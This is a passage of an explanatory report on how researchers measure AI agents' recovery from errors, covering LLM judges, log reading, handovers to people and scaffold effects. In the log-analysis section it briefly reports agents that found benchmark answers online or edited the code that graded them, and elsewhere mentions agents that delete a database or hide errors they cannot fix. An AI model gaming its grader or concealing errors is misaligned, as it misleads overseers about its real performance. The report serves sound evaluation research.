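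The better judge explains only part of the rise, because the measure of success changed too. The 85.0% counts a task as passed if any of three runs succeeded. If the official figure is for single runs, three independent tries at equally hard tasks would raise it to 83% even with the old judge. Tasks differ in difficulty, so the gain from extra tries would be smaller. In ShellBench, extra tries added about 17 points to a similar starting rate. The same gain would take GPT-5.5 to about 62%, leaving about 23 points to be explained by the judge and any other differences between the two set-ups.

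Sometimes a transcript doesn't show whether the run succeeded. Naagarajan and Streif had Mistral-Small-24B read 660 τ-bench runs and classify each as failed or successful. It labelled 99% as failed, although 64 had succeeded. In random pairs of one failed and one successful run, it gave the failed run the higher probability of failure only 43% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Success in τ-bench depends on the final state of the database, and some tasks require no change, so a successful run can end with the same polite handover as a failed one. The study used a small model with a single prompt, and a judge that could query the database might do far better.

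Even a strong judge that can open the agent's files makes mistakes. ShellBench's judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, agreed with human annotators on 89.9% of 278 criteria. On safety criteria, the annotators confirmed 81 of its 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails. When it graded 40 submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. Small errors add up when a run has to meet every criterion. On a task with eight criteria, a judge that wrongly fails 2% of the criteria an agent has met will fail about 15% of perfect runs.

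### Reading the whole run

Since a final result doesn't reveal repairs, researchers have to read the steps in between to count them.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make a broader case for this in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They read hundreds of agent logs and compared their findings with reports from safety organisations. Some scores were too high because agents had found the answers online or edited the code that graded them, while others were too low because of faults in the test. A scoring bug, for example, led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Faulty and ambiguous tasks also caused τ-bench's airline results to understate the share of tasks solved in all five runs by nearly 50%. Faults like these distort recovery rates too, because an agent can't repair an "error" that exists only in a mistaken reference solution.

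How carefully researchers need to read depends on their question. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a few confirmed cases are enough to show that an agent sometimes deletes a database, so the search should mainly avoid missing any. A recovery rate is harder to establish. Overlooked errors can make it too high, as in ReInBench, and counting harmless detours as unrepaired errors makes it too low.

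Having a strong model read logs can cost more than running the agents, although Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading logs costs far less than running more evaluations. Hu and colleagues estimate that they spent about $530 to have GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3 resume their failed runs, and about $2,160 to judge the results. They also paid ten graduate students to label the original failures.

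Another approach is to build the environment so that it records the meaning of each step. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), Chung, Byun and colleagues built ten websites that log events such as "opened this product page" while the agent clicks and types. Three small agents had nearly the same success rate (between 34% and 37%) but failed in different ways. UI-TARS found the right item more often than GUI-Owl (49.2% against 43.3%) but was less likely to finish the task after finding the item (73.9% against 78.6%).

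Because the logs are exact, Chung and colleagues can also compare a failed run with a successful one and find the last state the two runs shared. When the runs then took different paths, the failing agent's first wrong step was most often to open the wrong item's page. An agent that does this but later opens the right page and acts on it loses no marks on their measure of finding the right item, so a simple kind of recovery counts as success on that measure. Comparing runs this way needs no human labels, but it works only on sites built for it.

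### Handing the task to a person

An agent that can't repair its error may pass the task to a person. This isn't self-recovery, but it can be the best outcome for the user. Suppose an agent turns on roaming for the wrong line, the customer is charged, and the agent isn't allowed to issue refunds. It should turn roaming off, tell the customer what happened, and refer the refund to a human colleague with a note of what it changed.

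If a test counted every handover to a person as recovery, an agent could get a perfect score by handing over every task. In one of Naagarajan and Streif's failed airline runs, the agent's only action was to transfer the customer to a person. Without any credit for handovers, though, an agent that reports an error it can't fix scores no better than one that hides it.

Agents turn to people more as problems accumulate. In *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, Bai, Ding and Taylor (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 twelve simulated healthcare tasks, such as registering emergency patients. Each of the 120 runs had three rounds of growing trouble with equipment, patients and staffing, and earlier problems stayed unresolved. In the first round, the agents asked for human support in 10 of the 120 plans and never left the core of the task to a person. By the third round, they asked for support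 in all 120 plans and depended on a person to complete the task in 88.

Each round was designed to leave the agent with fewer options, so asking for more help may have been sensible. Bai and colleagues recorded whether agents asked for help, but not whether they were right to. The agents also only wrote plans, so the results don't show whether any handover would have worked. Even in the third round, only 34 of the 120 plans explicitly mentioned a limit on what the agent could do.

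A recovery test could report handovers to a person as a separate outcome and check whether each was necessary. A handover creates avoidable work if the agent had the tools and permission to repair the error, but an agent that lacks either should hand over. The test should also check the note the agent leaves, because a colleague who isn't told about the error has to find it themselves.

### Separating the model from the scaffold

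Every rate in the opening table is for a model running in a particular scaffold. In CUA-Recovery, GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and Kimi-K3 in a general scaffold written by the researchers. Two of the other agents could use only the mouse and keyboard, while the rest also had a command line. The differences between the agents' recovery rates therefore can't be attributed to the models alone.

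To separate the two, researchers can run every model in every scaffold, as Koc and colleagues did for ordinary task success. Each pair's score is then

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + remainder

Across the 11 models that ran in all five scaffolds, the model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores, the scaffold for 0.4% and the remainder for 4.0%. The remainder includes chance as well as any effect of a model doing unusually well or badly in a particular scaffold.

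These shares depend heavily on which models are included. The 11 models ranged from very weak to very strong, which makes almost any other difference look small. Among the best five, the model's share fell to 65.6% and the scaffold's rose to 16.5%. Changing the scaffold could also reverse a ranking. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in a scaffold called Pi but trailed it by 7.6 points in Claude Code.

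The scaffold may matter more for recovery than for ordinary success, because it controls how often a failed call is retried and how much of the history the model can see. ShellBench didn't measure recovery, so its results can't show whether this is true. A suitable test would start every model in every scaffold from the same checkpoints, and run each pair several times to measure how much of the remainder is due to chance. Hu and colleagues have already solved one practical problem by storing actions in a shared format, which lets one agent continue from another's history.

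Even then, a scaffold combines prompts, tools and memory, so the researchers would have to change one part at a time. In CUA-Recovery, for example, they could give the same models a history of 40 steps instead of 20 and see whether agents that take over late complete more tasks.
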